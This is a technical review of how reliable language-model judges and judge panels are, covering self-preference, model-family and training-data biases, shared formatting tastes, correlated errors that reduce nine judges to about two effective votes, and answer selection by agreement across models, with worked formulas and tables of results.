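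Dropping self-votes would reduce self-preference bias, and here it would also change the ranking. With all votes counted, GPT-5.6 Sol came fourth with a mean rank of 4.30 and Claude Sonnet 5 came fifth with 4.39. The published figures imply that without self-votes they would swap places, with Sonnet at about 4.47 and Sol at about 4.67. Some bias would remain, because a judge that moves its own answer up three places also pushes three competitors down by one. Removing the judge's own answer from its ranking and renumbering the rest corrects this.

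Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, obtained a more mixed result with 20 models and 100 everyday requests. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every response from 0 to 10. The researchers treated two responses as equal in quality if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Each of the 20 models then judged its own responses against equally good ones, in both orders. Its self-preference is

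$$\beta_i = \rho_i - \rho_i^{\text{null}}$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the share of pairs in which model $i$ chooses its own response in both orders. For the baseline, model $i$ judges pairs of equally good responses by other models, with one response in each pair designated in advance. The baseline $\rho_i^{\text{null}}$ is the share of these pairs in which model $i$ chooses the designated response in both orders.

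| Judge | Chooses its own response | Baseline | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 0.741 | 0.434 | +0.307 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.566 | 0.341 | +0.226 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 0.395 | 0.371 | +0.024 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.007 | 0.007 | −0.001 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.193 | 0.422 | −0.229 |

Eight models favoured their own responses, nine favoured other models' responses, and three were close to neutral. A model's bias had no clear relation to the quality of its writing. A value near zero doesn't always mean that a model judges fairly. Llama-3.2-3B almost never chose the same response in both presentation orders, so it had little opportunity to favour any model's responses.

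Subtracting the baseline can't entirely remove general tastes, such as a liking for a certain style, though Yang and colleagues write that it does. A judge that likes bulleted lists and also writes them will choose its own response unusually often. The baseline won't rise to match, because in a pair written by other models, either response may be the designated one. So the measure includes tastes that a judge would apply to anyone's work. It also depends on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identifying which responses are equally good. On cases chosen to be difficult, three people who grouped 1,000 of the responses by quality agreed with the automatic classification of pairs 79.8% of the time.

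The same study tried to reduce the bias in four models that favoured themselves. The judge chose the better response on each of five criteria (relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity) instead of scoring each response separately, and the majority of the five choices decided the result. The bias fell by 31.5% on average, but LongCat's fell by 69.9%, so the average reduction for the other three must have been much smaller, somewhere between 10% and 19%.

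Other experiments suggest that some apparent self-preference is a measurement error. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) compared judges' preference for their own answers with a baseline from models of similar ability. On a set of mathematics problems, the comparison reduced measured self-preference by almost 99%, which suggests that the judges were unsure about hard questions rather than favouring themselves. On the multiple-choice questions of MMLU, 7 of 11 models still showed a significant preference for their own answers.

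*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested self-preference without any writing to judge. Ten models each picked 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, and all ten then rated the selections on a seven-point scale. Several rated their own selections much higher, but the other judges also rated those selections much higher. After adjusting for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judges, and excluding two judges that gave nearly everything the same score, the researchers found a remaining self-preference of 0.003 points. A simple program could still identify which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance. If this result carries over to ordinary responses, self-preference depends mostly on wording and format, which remain when the model's name is hidden.

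Chae and colleagues labelled selections "your own selection" or "another language model", sometimes falsely. The same selections scored about 0.4 points higher when labelled as the judge's own, regardless of their true source, and all ten judges showed the effect. Ordinary model names, however, made little difference in Ansari and colleagues' study, perhaps because a judge doesn't reliably connect a product name with itself.

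Each judge's self-preference favors a different response, so it lowers agreement. Shuffling the responses doesn't reduce this bias. Adding judges does, because each model's own vote becomes a smaller part of its response's total.

### Familiar text and similar models

Self-preference is the extreme case of a judge's tendency to favour responses from its own model family, and dropping self-votes doesn't remove the rest of that tendency. In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, no judge saw its own writing, but each family's responses still received more support from the judge of that family than from the other three judges. The difference was 3.4 percentage points for Llama and 8.4 for Gemma, with Qwen and Yi in between.

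Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for other families would have been misleading. By that measure, Qwen looked very biased and Yi looked fair, but only because Qwen's responses were the best and Yi's were the weakest.

Judges seem to favour text from their own model family partly because it is more predictable to them. A language model assigns a probability to each successive piece of a text, and the probability per piece was roughly twice as high for text from the judge's own family as for text from other families. Controlling for this reduced the family effect in the statistical model by 61%. The experiment didn't vary predictability independently, so it can't prove that predictability causes the preference.

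Two models from different companies can still be too similar. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures how similar two models are by comparing their answers to multiple-choice questions. The measure corrects for chance as Cohen's kappa does, except that the expected agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracies would reach. A high value therefore means that the models make the same mistakes, not just that both are accurate.

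Nine judges then decided, without an answer key, whether free-text answers from 39 models were correct. Each judge accepted more answers from models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains some of this, because models similar to a good judge tend to be good themselves. But after the researchers controlled for each model's true accuracy, the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time on the multiple-choice version and Llama-3.1-70B 51%.

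If a judge has no reference answer and makes the same mistake as the model that wrote the answer, the wrong answer looks right. A model can therefore get much of the benefit of voting for itself when the judge is another model that is similar to it.

Adding judges from unrelated models reduces this bias, but adding judges from a family already on the panel makes it worse. In Awuni and colleagues' data, moving away from an equal balance of families changed the result of 18.5% of comparisons. The bias lowers agreement between judges from different families, because their preferences differ, and raises it between judges from the same family. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes are becoming more alike as the models become more capable, which would gradually replace the judges' separate preferences with a shared one.

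### Judges and the models trained on their output

Two models can also be related through their training data. Developers often train a new model on responses written by an existing one, which is cheaper than paying people to write them. If the existing model or a relative of it later judges the new one, it may favour the new model's answers. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this problem in *Preference Leakage* and measured it by training three copies of the same small model, each on 30,000 responses from either GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3. Those three larger models then judged the trained copies against each other.

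Let $W_{ii}$ be the win rate that student $i$ gets from its own teacher and $W_{ij}$ the win rate it gets from the other student's teacher. The leakage score for a pair of students is the average, over the two, of

$$\frac{W_{ii} - A_i}{A_i}, \qquad A_i = \frac{W_{ii} + W_{ij}}{2}$$

The score was 23.6% for the students of GPT-4o and Gemini. That corresponds, for example, to a student winning 62% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 38% when the rival teacher does. But the score was about zero for the students of GPT-4o and Llama.

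Leakage was weaker when the judge was related to the teacher but was not the same model. It was 8.9% when the two were closely related versions from the same company, and 2.8% when the judge was from an older series. Leakage rose steadily with the share of the training data that the teacher had written, and there was no threshold below which it disappeared.

When asked which responses came from their students, the judges did no better than guessing. A small program trained for the purpose identified the right student 82.4% of the time, so the responses had a recognisable style. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the responses to remove that style, leakage between the GPT-4o and Gemini students fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. A judge can apparently favour a style without being able to tell whose it is, and an instruction not to guess the author won't prevent that.

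Paraphrasing does not reliably correct a judge's bias toward its students. In a separate test on human-labelled comparisons, it slightly increased the imbalance between errors that favoured the judge's students and errors that went against them. Adjusting the judge's scores with held-out examples reduced the imbalance from 17.8 to 7.3.

Shuffling and dropping self-votes don't help here, because the judge and the student are different models. Extra judges help only if they aren't connected to the same teacher. An evaluator usually can't check this, since most companies don't publish their training data. If one popular model has supplied training data to most of the panel, those judges may all favor its style, which would raise agreement.

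### Length, formatting and other shared tastes

Most judges seem to rate long, well-formatted responses higher, whoever wrote them. In Ansari and colleagues' medical study, doubling the length of an answer was associated with a gain of 1.31 places in the ranking, though the longer answers may have been more complete.

Comparing judges with people on the same responses is a better test. *Judging the Judges* (2026) did this for markdown, the formatting code that produces headings and bullet points. On 30 pairs of responses, four of five judges chose the formatted version 17 to 40 percentage points more often than people did. The fifth, GPT-4o, chose it about as often as people did. Thirty pairs are too few for precise figures, but most of the judges favored formatting more than people did.

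Shuffling, hiding names and dropping self-votes do not remove a bias that all the judges share, and adding judges of the same kind makes the biased result look more certain. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) likewise says that the standard defences reduce differences among judges but not the biases they share. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), which evaluates automated literature reviews, two judges from different companies agreed on more than 70% of comparisons for every criterion, including criteria on which they matched experts poorly. The paper attributes this to both judges preferring fluent, well-presented text to well-supported claims.

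*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) provides figures that can be used to estimate how much a larger panel would help. Five judges and three people scored 1,182 responses to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. The table gives the average correlations between two judges, between two people, and between a judge and a person.

| Criterion | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person | Estimate for very large groups |
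|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural use of language | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 | 0.58 |
| Freedom from invented facts | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 | 0.67 |
| Meeting the task's requirements | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 | 0.83 |

The last column applies a standard correction for noise, dividing the judge-person correlation by the square root of the product of the other two correlations. It estimates how well the average of a very large panel of judges would correlate with the average of a very large group of people if individual differences cancelled out. For natural use of language, judges agreed with one another as well as people did, but adding similar judges would not raise the correlation with people above about 0.58. Judges matched people most closely on the task's requirements, the only criterion they could check against something explicit.

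## Nine judges that carry about two independent votes

Adding judges to a panel doesn't remove the mistakes they share, so a large panel helps less when its members often err on the same items. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, posted in May 2026, Guneet Kohli of Apple measured this overlap for nine judges and concluded that they were worth about two independent ones.

### The Condorcet jury theorem

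The case for large panels goes back to a theorem about juries that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. The jury chooses by majority between two verdicts, one of which is correct. If each juror has the same probability of being right, above one half, and the jurors are independent, the probability that the majority is right increases with the size of the jury and approaches 1.

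Suppose three judges are each right 70% of the time, independently of one another. All three are right with probability 0.7³, or 34.3%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 44.1%. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. With nine such judges this rises to 90%, and with 25 to 98%. But if each judge is right only 40% of the time, a majority of nine is right 27% of the time.

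Judges on a panel can make correlated errors even though they usually can't see one another's verdicts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), voters who never influence each other can still be wrong together because they share evidence, concepts or working conditions. Language models on a panel all read the same response, and they probably learned from much of the same text.

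Suppose four questions in five are ordinary, and each judge is right on 80% of them. The rest are misleading, and each judge is right on only 30% of those. Within each kind of question the judges err independently, and each judge is still right 70% of the time overall. But a majority of nine is right on 80.4% of questions instead of 90%. A much larger panel would do slightly worse, at 80%, because it would get every ordinary question right and every misleading one wrong.

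The theorem doesn't apply to this example in either form. The judges' errors are correlated across all the questions. The errors are independent within the misleading questions, but each judge gets those questions wrong more often than right. The encyclopedia calls this a fundamental tension between independence and competence.

### From nine judges to 2.18 votes

Kohli's nine judges came from seven model families: GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, two Llama 4 models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. They judged 1,000 items from each of three inference datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, a judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it chooses the more plausible of two explanations for what happened between two events. Each item had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the majority label as correct.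 The judges also chose the better of two responses on 1,000 items from RewardBench, which has its own answer key.

To count effective votes, score each judge 1 on an item if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of one judge's scores across the items, and $\bar{\phi}$ the average correlation between two judges' scores. The mean score of $k$ judges then has the variance

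$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\left(1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}\right)$$

The mean of $n$ independent judges would have a variance of $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal and solving for $n$ gives the number of effective votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

Survey statisticians use this formula to account for similar answers from people in the same household or town. On MNLI the average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges count as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 effective votes. Five judges already provide 1.96 on average, and adding more judges that are just as correlated can't raise the count above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The formula assumes that all pairs of judges are about equally correlated, but a second method without that assumption gave almost the same result, 2.16.

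Nine human labels would also count as fewer than nine independent votes. Kohli drew ten of each item's 100 human labels at random. Such draws are independent once the item is fixed, but they amounted to only 5.8, 4.8 and 4.0 effective votes on the three datasets because people depart from the majority label more often on ambiguous items. By the same formula, nine human labels would count as about 5.5, 4.6 and 3.9 votes, compared with 2.18, 2.35 and 2.48 for the nine models. Kohli estimates that the panel loses about three-quarters of its nominal independence, but the loss is between 36% and 60% when the baseline is nine human labels rather than nine fully independent votes.

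### What nine independent judges would achieve

To find out how much the correlation reduces accuracy, Kohli simulated nine judges with the same individual weaknesses but independent errors. Kohli sorted the items into three difficulty levels by how much the human annotators disagreed, then counted how often each judge gave each verdict for each correct label at each level. The simulation drew each judge's verdict on each item independently from these counts, took the majority, and repeated this 10,000 times.

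| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge | Simulated independent panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The real panel fell short of the simulated one by 8 to 22 percentage points on the inference datasets and by about 7 on RewardBench. Kohli calls this shortfall the Condorcet gap.

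Even a better panel might not be able to close the gap. The simulation treats each mistake as one that an independent judge would probably not repeat, but some items may be hard for every model in ways that human disagreement doesn't reveal. When Kohli used ten levels of difficulty instead of three, difficulty explained between 13% and 34% of the gap, depending on the dataset. A finer measure might explain more. The 94% figure for MNLI is also based on the assumption that a good panel could predict the human majority even where people were almost evenly split.

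### When all nine judges agree

All nine judges gave the same verdict on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI items, and that verdict was wrong on 29 of them, or 9.1%. Kohli estimates that the figure would be about 0.02% if the judges were independent. On another 22 items, every judge was wrong but they split between the two incorrect labels. Unanimity is still a useful sign, because the panel was right on 90.9% of the unanimous items and only 63.1% of the items where the judges disagreed.

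For about half of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, the panel labeled the item a contradiction and people didn't, although contradictions make up only 16.5% of the dataset.

The number of effective votes depends only on correlations between pairs of judges, so it doesn't determine how often the whole panel is wrong together. Three judges that are each wrong half the time, with no correlation between any two of them, could all be wrong together on a quarter of items or on none. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), 67 models were solving mathematics problems rather than judging answers, and all of them failed on the same 5.2% of problems. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. The 5.2% is only 17 problems, but the result suggests that pairwise figures can understate the risk of unanimous error.

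The human labels are also doubtful on many of the 51 items. Thirty-six of them came from the third of the dataset where people disagreed most, and on 22 no label received half of the human votes. On average, 35% of people had chosen the panel's "wrong" answer. Some of the panel's answers may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence. In the third where people agreed most, all nine judges were wrong on only 5 of 334 items.

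Ambiguity can't explain the whole result, though. Kohli repeated the count on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed and found 2.67 effective votes, not much more than before. On RewardBench, where answers are fixed, the count was 1.99 effective votes.

A few mistakes in a fixed answer key can make judges look much less independent than they are. Suppose 3% of RewardBench's labels are wrong and each judge independently errs on 7% of items. When a label is wrong, most of the judges will correctly disagree with it and be marked wrong. Their measured errors would then correlate at about 0.25, and nine judges would count as three effective votes. Rechecking the items that every judge got "wrong" would show how much of the measured correlation comes from mistaken labels.

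### Changing the prompts, the reasoning and the families

Kohli tried to make the judges less alike. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and adding randomness to the models' output left the MNLI panel at 2.15 to 2.18 effective votes. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the average correlation to 0.456, reduced the number of effective votes to 1.94, and lowered accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%. Kohli attributes this to shared reasoning amplifying shared errors.

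Choosing one judge per family didn't help either. A panel of the most accurate judge from each of the seven families had 1.93 effective votes, while panels of seven drawn from all nine judges averaged 2.09. But this is a weak test of diversity, because only OpenAI and Meta had two judges to choose between. The selection dropped only GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Scout, whose errors happened to be among the least like the others'. The correlations between individual pairs are stronger evidence. They averaged about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 across families, and the most correlated pair, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

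Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested whether models from different families share fewer errors. They had 15 open models judge claims as true or false, and read the verdicts from the models' internal activity instead of their written answers. Pairing models from different families lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second way of reading the verdicts, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Shared errors also depend on how often each model is wrong, so replacing a judge with a less similar but less accurate one may not reduce them.

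Even so, votes from different models are better than repeated votes from one. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), panels of copies of a single Qwen3 model had error correlations of at least 0.94. At a correlation of 0.94, five votes are equivalent to about 1.05 independent votes.

### Better weights and the best judge

Weighting the judges closed little of the gap in Kohli's experiment. Dawid and Skene's method, which estimates each judge's error rates from the verdicts alone, lowered accuracy on MNLI but raised it on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 89.5%. That closed about 11% of the AlphaNLI gap, the best stable result on any dataset. Weighting judges by their accuracy on labelled items raised accuracy on MNLI by only 0.2 points. A third method used the correlations to give redundant judges less weight. It closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI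 by 2.5 points.

Kohli goes too far in concluding that no weighting can get a third independent vote from a panel that has about 2.2, because the effective-vote formula assumes equal weights. The same objection applies to Kohli's expectation that methods such as CARE, which model the judges' shared tastes, will face this limit. Giving all the weight to the best judge would have closed 46% of the gap on SNLI, 33% on AlphaNLI and 41% on RewardBench. Weights proportional to accuracy probably did so little because they were nearly equal. On MNLI, for example, the judges' accuracies ranged only from 64% to 72%.

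However, an evaluator without labels can't tell which judge is best, and the best judge varies by task. An evaluator who chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 because it was the best judge on SNLI would have got 68.3% on MNLI, compared with the panel's 72.0%. The average judge was right 67.5% of the time on MNLI, so the panel was on average 4.5 points better than a judge picked at random.

It also helps explain why earlier studies were more favourable to panels. Kohli attributes Verga and colleagues' gains to comparing the panel with the average judge, but their main comparison was with GPT-4, which they had not selected by testing it on the task. A panel can beat an average judge or a well-known one and still lose to its own best member.

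Choosing and scoring the best judge on the same items also overstates its accuracy, since some of its lead is luck. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (Donghwan Kim, 2026) measured this effect with models that answered questions instead of judging responses. On three datasets, a majority vote of three models beat the best of the three in 10%, 5% and 1% of combinations. When Kim chose the best model on half the questions and compared it with the vote on the other half, the figures rose to 16%, 13% and 3%. The best model still usually won, but finding it took hundreds of labelled questions.

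### Shared mistakes in more than 350 models

Like Kohli's nine judges, other language models often make the same mistakes as each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

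Models from the same company or with the same basic design shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers accounted for company and design, which fits Goel and colleagues' finding that mistakes become more alike as models improve. Some of this overlap may not reflect flaws in the models. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so models would share more errors than if they picked wrong options at random. A mistake in the answer key would also make good models appear to agree on a wrong answer, and this would affect the most accurate models most because they make few other errors.

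Kim and colleagues then used several models as judges, treating each judge's own answers as the key. The judges gave weaker models too much credit and stronger models too little. Suppose a judge is right on 80% of questions, including all of the 60% that a weaker model gets right. Both are wrong on the 20% that the judge misses. If they choose the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, the judge accepts another 12%, and the weaker model appears to score 72%. Now suppose a stronger model gets 90% right, including everything the judge gets right. The judge rejects the 10% that only the stronger model gets right. Both are wrong on the last 10%, and if they again choose the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, the judge accepts another 6%. The stronger model appears to score 86%, which is 14 points above the weaker model instead of the true 30.

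### Similar writing and contested taste

Even on open-ended questions, where there is no wrong answer to share, models may apply similar standards for a good response. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. They converted each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how similar the lists were. The average similarity between responses from two different models ranged from 71% to 82%, depending on the pair. Two Qwen models produced an identical sentence when asked for a motto for a page about success and wealth.

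These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how similar responses with different ideas would be. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that responses to the same request were typically 70–72% similar even when they expressed different ideas. Much of the resemblance therefore comes from answering the same question. Some of it remains unexplained, because the original study's pairs exceeded 80% similarity two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. Neither study collected human responses to the same requests, so it is unclear whether models are more alike than people.

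Jiang and colleagues also tested model judges directly, using 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses. The judges' scores followed the average human rating less closely when people disagreed about a response or when the responses were of similar quality. An evaluator without an answer key most needs help in these cases, since a panel isn't needed to identify an obviously better response.

When responses have nearly the same average rating, there is little real difference to detect, so any rater's scores will correlate less with the average. The drop therefore doesn't prove that the judges are especially bad at these cases. A fairer standard would be how well one person's ratings predict the average of the other 24 on the same responses. If the correlation dropped less for people than for the judges, the judges would be missing something that people can see.

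### Newer judges and longer answers

The main finding holds for newer models. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested 32 models from ten companies, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on the same three inference datasets. The panel had 1.97, 2.23 and 2.00 effective votes, which imply average error correlations of 0.49, 0.43 and 0.48, compared with 0.39, 0.35 and 0.33 for Kohli's nine judges. With more than three times as many judges, the panel had slightly fewer effective votes than Kohli's, but it also included more models from the same companies.

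Li, Yu and Li also tested the panel without assuming that one label was correct. If 60% of people choose one label, 30% another and 10% the third, an ideal panel would divide its votes in the same way. The researchers measured how far the panel's division was from the human one, then calculated how many randomly chosen people would come equally close. The panel looks somewhat better when minority opinions count as legitimate, but its 32 judges still came only as close as 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 people would on the three datasets.

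Choosing the panel's members carefully helped more than adding judges. The researchers started with the five or seven most accurate models and replaced up to two of them with models whose errors were less similar. The new members ranked between 15th and 32nd in accuracy, but the panel's accuracy rose in all eight tests, by 0.1 to 1.1 points. However, the researchers needed human labels to find these panels and measured the gains on the same items they had used for the search.

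In all these experiments, the judges chose from two or three labels. In *RoPoLL* (2026), 13 judges instead scored open-ended responses on several qualities. The average correlation between two judges was 0.49 on two datasets and 0.71 on a third. These seem to be correlations between the judges' scores, not their errors. Good judges' scores should correlate because some responses are better than others, so the panel's true limits are probably higher than the roughly 2.0 and 1.4 effective votes that these correlations would imply.

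Comparing a panel's accuracy with its best member's avoids that problem. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), judges graded responses against written criteria, and panels that took the median grade did not reliably beat the most accurate single judge on any dataset. The study also looked at 83 cases that Jev, a specialised grading model, had confidently graded differently from the reference label. A panel of three language models gave the same grade as Jev in 82 of them. Either four different systems made the same mistakes or some of the labels were wrong, and the agreement figures alone don't show which.

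## Agreement among models that solve the problem themselves

The judges in the previous section gave verdicts, such as which of two responses was better. Models can also agree on the answer to a problem. Several models can solve a mathematics problem separately, without seeing any candidate responses, and an evaluator can then pick the candidate whose final answer matches the one most of them reached. This method has produced the strongest evidence that agreement can track correctness, though mostly on problems with short, definite answers.

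### From repeated samples to different models

The idea began with a single model, in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). Wang, Wei and colleagues had a model solve the same problem many times, with some randomness, and took its most common final answer. They reasoned that several correct approaches often lead to the right answer, while mistaken ones tend to lead to different answers. With 40 samples per problem, the method raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%.

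Repeated samples don't help when a model keeps making the same mistake. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found that when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples gave the same answer to a GPQA question, that answer was wrong 48% of the time.

In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) therefore used different models. Qwen3-235B wrote 12 candidate solutions to each problem. DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 then each solved the problem once, without seeing the candidates or one another's work. A program chose the candidate whose final answer matched the most of these three solutions, and broke ties in favour of the answer more common among the 12 candidates. Although the panel has four model families, Qwen's answers count as votes only in a tie.

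Liu compared this with two methods that use only Qwen. One takes the most common answer among the 12 candidates, and the other has Qwen score each candidate from 0 to 10. The last column of the table shows how often at least one candidate was correct, which is the highest accuracy any method could reach.

| Test (number of problems) | Agreement across models | Repeated samples | Qwen's own scores | A correct candidate exists |
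|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (30) | 56.7% | 36.7% | 30.0% | 56.7% |
| AIME 2025 (30) | 40.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 43.3% |
| OlympiadBench (674) | 72.6% | 65.4% | 62.2% | 79.1% |
| MATH-500 (500) | 96.6% | 95.2% | 93.2% | 98.6% |
| GSM8K (1,319) | 97.2% | 96.7% | 95.9% | 97.9% |
| GPQA (198) | 35.9% | 33.3% | 26.3% | 53.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (1,000) | 46.2% | 43.8% | 43.9% | 48.9% |

On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, agreement across models found a correct candidate whenever there was one. But the set has only 30 problems, so the 20-point lead over repeated samples is 17 correct answers against 11. Liu reports a p-value of 0.001. A sign test gives a probability of 1/64, or 0.016, that all six problems where the two methods differed would favour agreement across models by luck. The 7-point gain on OlympiadBench is better evidence because it comes from almost 50 additional correct answers.

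On GPQA, the lead over repeated samples was five questions, too few to rule out chance. When DeepSeek, rather than Qwen, wrote the candidate answers, the lead grew to 6.6 points on GPQA and was again 20 points on AIME 2024, but there was no difference on AIME 2025.

### Why wrong answers scatter

An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Models that solve the problem correctly all give the same number, while models that make different mistakes rarely do, so the correct answer can win with a minority of the votes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains the success of repeated sampling in the same way. Suppose each model is right 30% of the time and its wrong answers are spread evenly over ten other numbers. The right answer gets about 30% of the votes and each wrong one about 7%. If the models instead had to choose between "correct" and "incorrect", all the mistaken votes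 would go to the same verdict, which would win with 70%.

The danger is that all the models make the same mistake. Liu derives a formula for how often this happens, called the shared-error floor because no measure of agreement can detect these errors. The formula assumes that problems vary in difficulty and that, on any one problem, every model has the same chance of being right. Let $M$ be the number of models, $a$ their average accuracy, and $\rho$ the correlation between two models' errors. Let $s$ be the probability that a model, when wrong, gives the wrong answer that also attracts the others. With $k = 1/\rho - 1$,

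$$\text{Floor} = s^M \prod_{j=0}^{M-1} \frac{(1-a)k + j}{k + j}$$

The product is the probability that every model is wrong, and $s^M$ is the probability that they then all give the same wrong answer. Take four models with an accuracy of 0.7, an error correlation of 0.3 and an $s$ of 0.5. Then $k$ is 2.33 and $(1-a)k$ is 0.7, so the product is

$$\frac{0.7}{2.33} \times \frac{1.7}{3.33} \times \frac{2.7}{4.33} \times \frac{3.7}{5.33} \approx 0.30 \times 0.51 \times 0.62 \times 0.69 \approx 0.066$$

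The first model is wrong 30% of the time. When it is wrong, the problem is probably hard, so the second model is wrong 51% of the time, and the chance of error keeps rising for the third and fourth. All four are wrong on 6.6% of problems. Multiplying that by $0.5^4$, or 0.0625, gives a floor of about 0.4%. With independent errors, all four would be wrong on only 0.81% of problems and the floor would be 0.05%.

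With only two possible verdicts, all models that are wrong give the same verdict, so $s$ is 1 and the floor is the full 6.6%. The panel is unanimously wrong 16 times as often as before, even though the models are no less accurate and their errors are no more correlated. When $s$ is 1 and two models have the same error rate $q$, the formula becomes $q^2 + \rho q(1-q)$, which Gorbett and colleagues use for models that judge claims true or false.

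The result depends heavily on $s$. Raising $s$ from 0.5 to 0.6 doubles the floor for a panel of four. An evaluator can choose answers by agreement without an answer key, but needs one to measure $a$, $\rho$ and $s$. Liu estimates that a few hundred labelled problems are enough to measure them.

### The errors that models shared

To measure the floor, Liu had all four models answer each problem directly and counted all four votes.

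| Test | Accuracy of the most common answer | All four agree | Accuracy when all four agree | All four share a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 70.0% | 33.3% | 100% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 43.3% | 20.0% | 100% | 0% |
| MATH-500 | 95.6% | 85.0% | 99.5% | 0.4% |
| GSM8K | 97.3% | 93.5% | 98.5% | 1.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 73.4% | 53.4% | 92.5% | 4.0% |
| GPQA | 36.9% | 13.1% | 76.9% | 3.0% |
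| MMLU-Pro | 45.8% | 48.0% | 70.2% | 14.3% |

Liu describes the floor as near zero on competition mathematics. That holds for AIME and MATH-500 but not for OlympiadBench, where the floor is higher than on GPQA's science questions. The two perfect scores on AIME come from only 16 unanimous answers.

A low floor can also be misleading because it is a share of all problems, including those on which the models disagreed. GPQA's floor is 3.0%, but the models gave a unanimous answer to only 26 of its 198 questions, and six of those answers (23%) were wrong.

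Liu examined the six GPQA errors. Two were grading mistakes, such as a program rejecting "1, 2, and 4" because the answer key had no "and". In a third, all four models gave an energy per mole, while the key had the same quantity per gram. Others were clearer errors, such as a question about a particle accelerator on which all four models made the same assumption and calculated 2,500 revolutions instead of 3,536.

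Liu attributes MMLU-Pro's high floor to its format, arguing that ten options per question force wrong answers to coincide. The format can't be the whole explanation, because four wrong models choosing at random among nine wrong options would all choose the same one only 0.14% of the time. Models must be much more likely to choose some wrong options than others. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

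The way Liu set or graded the questions may also have caused some of the MMLU-Pro errors. Chen measured Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy at 85% on a sample of 200 MMLU-Pro questions, but Liu's panel, which includes that model, scored only 45.8%. The true floor is probably lower than 14.3%, because if Sonnet were wrong on 15% of Liu's questions, the other three models would have had to repeat nearly all of its mistakes to produce that figure.

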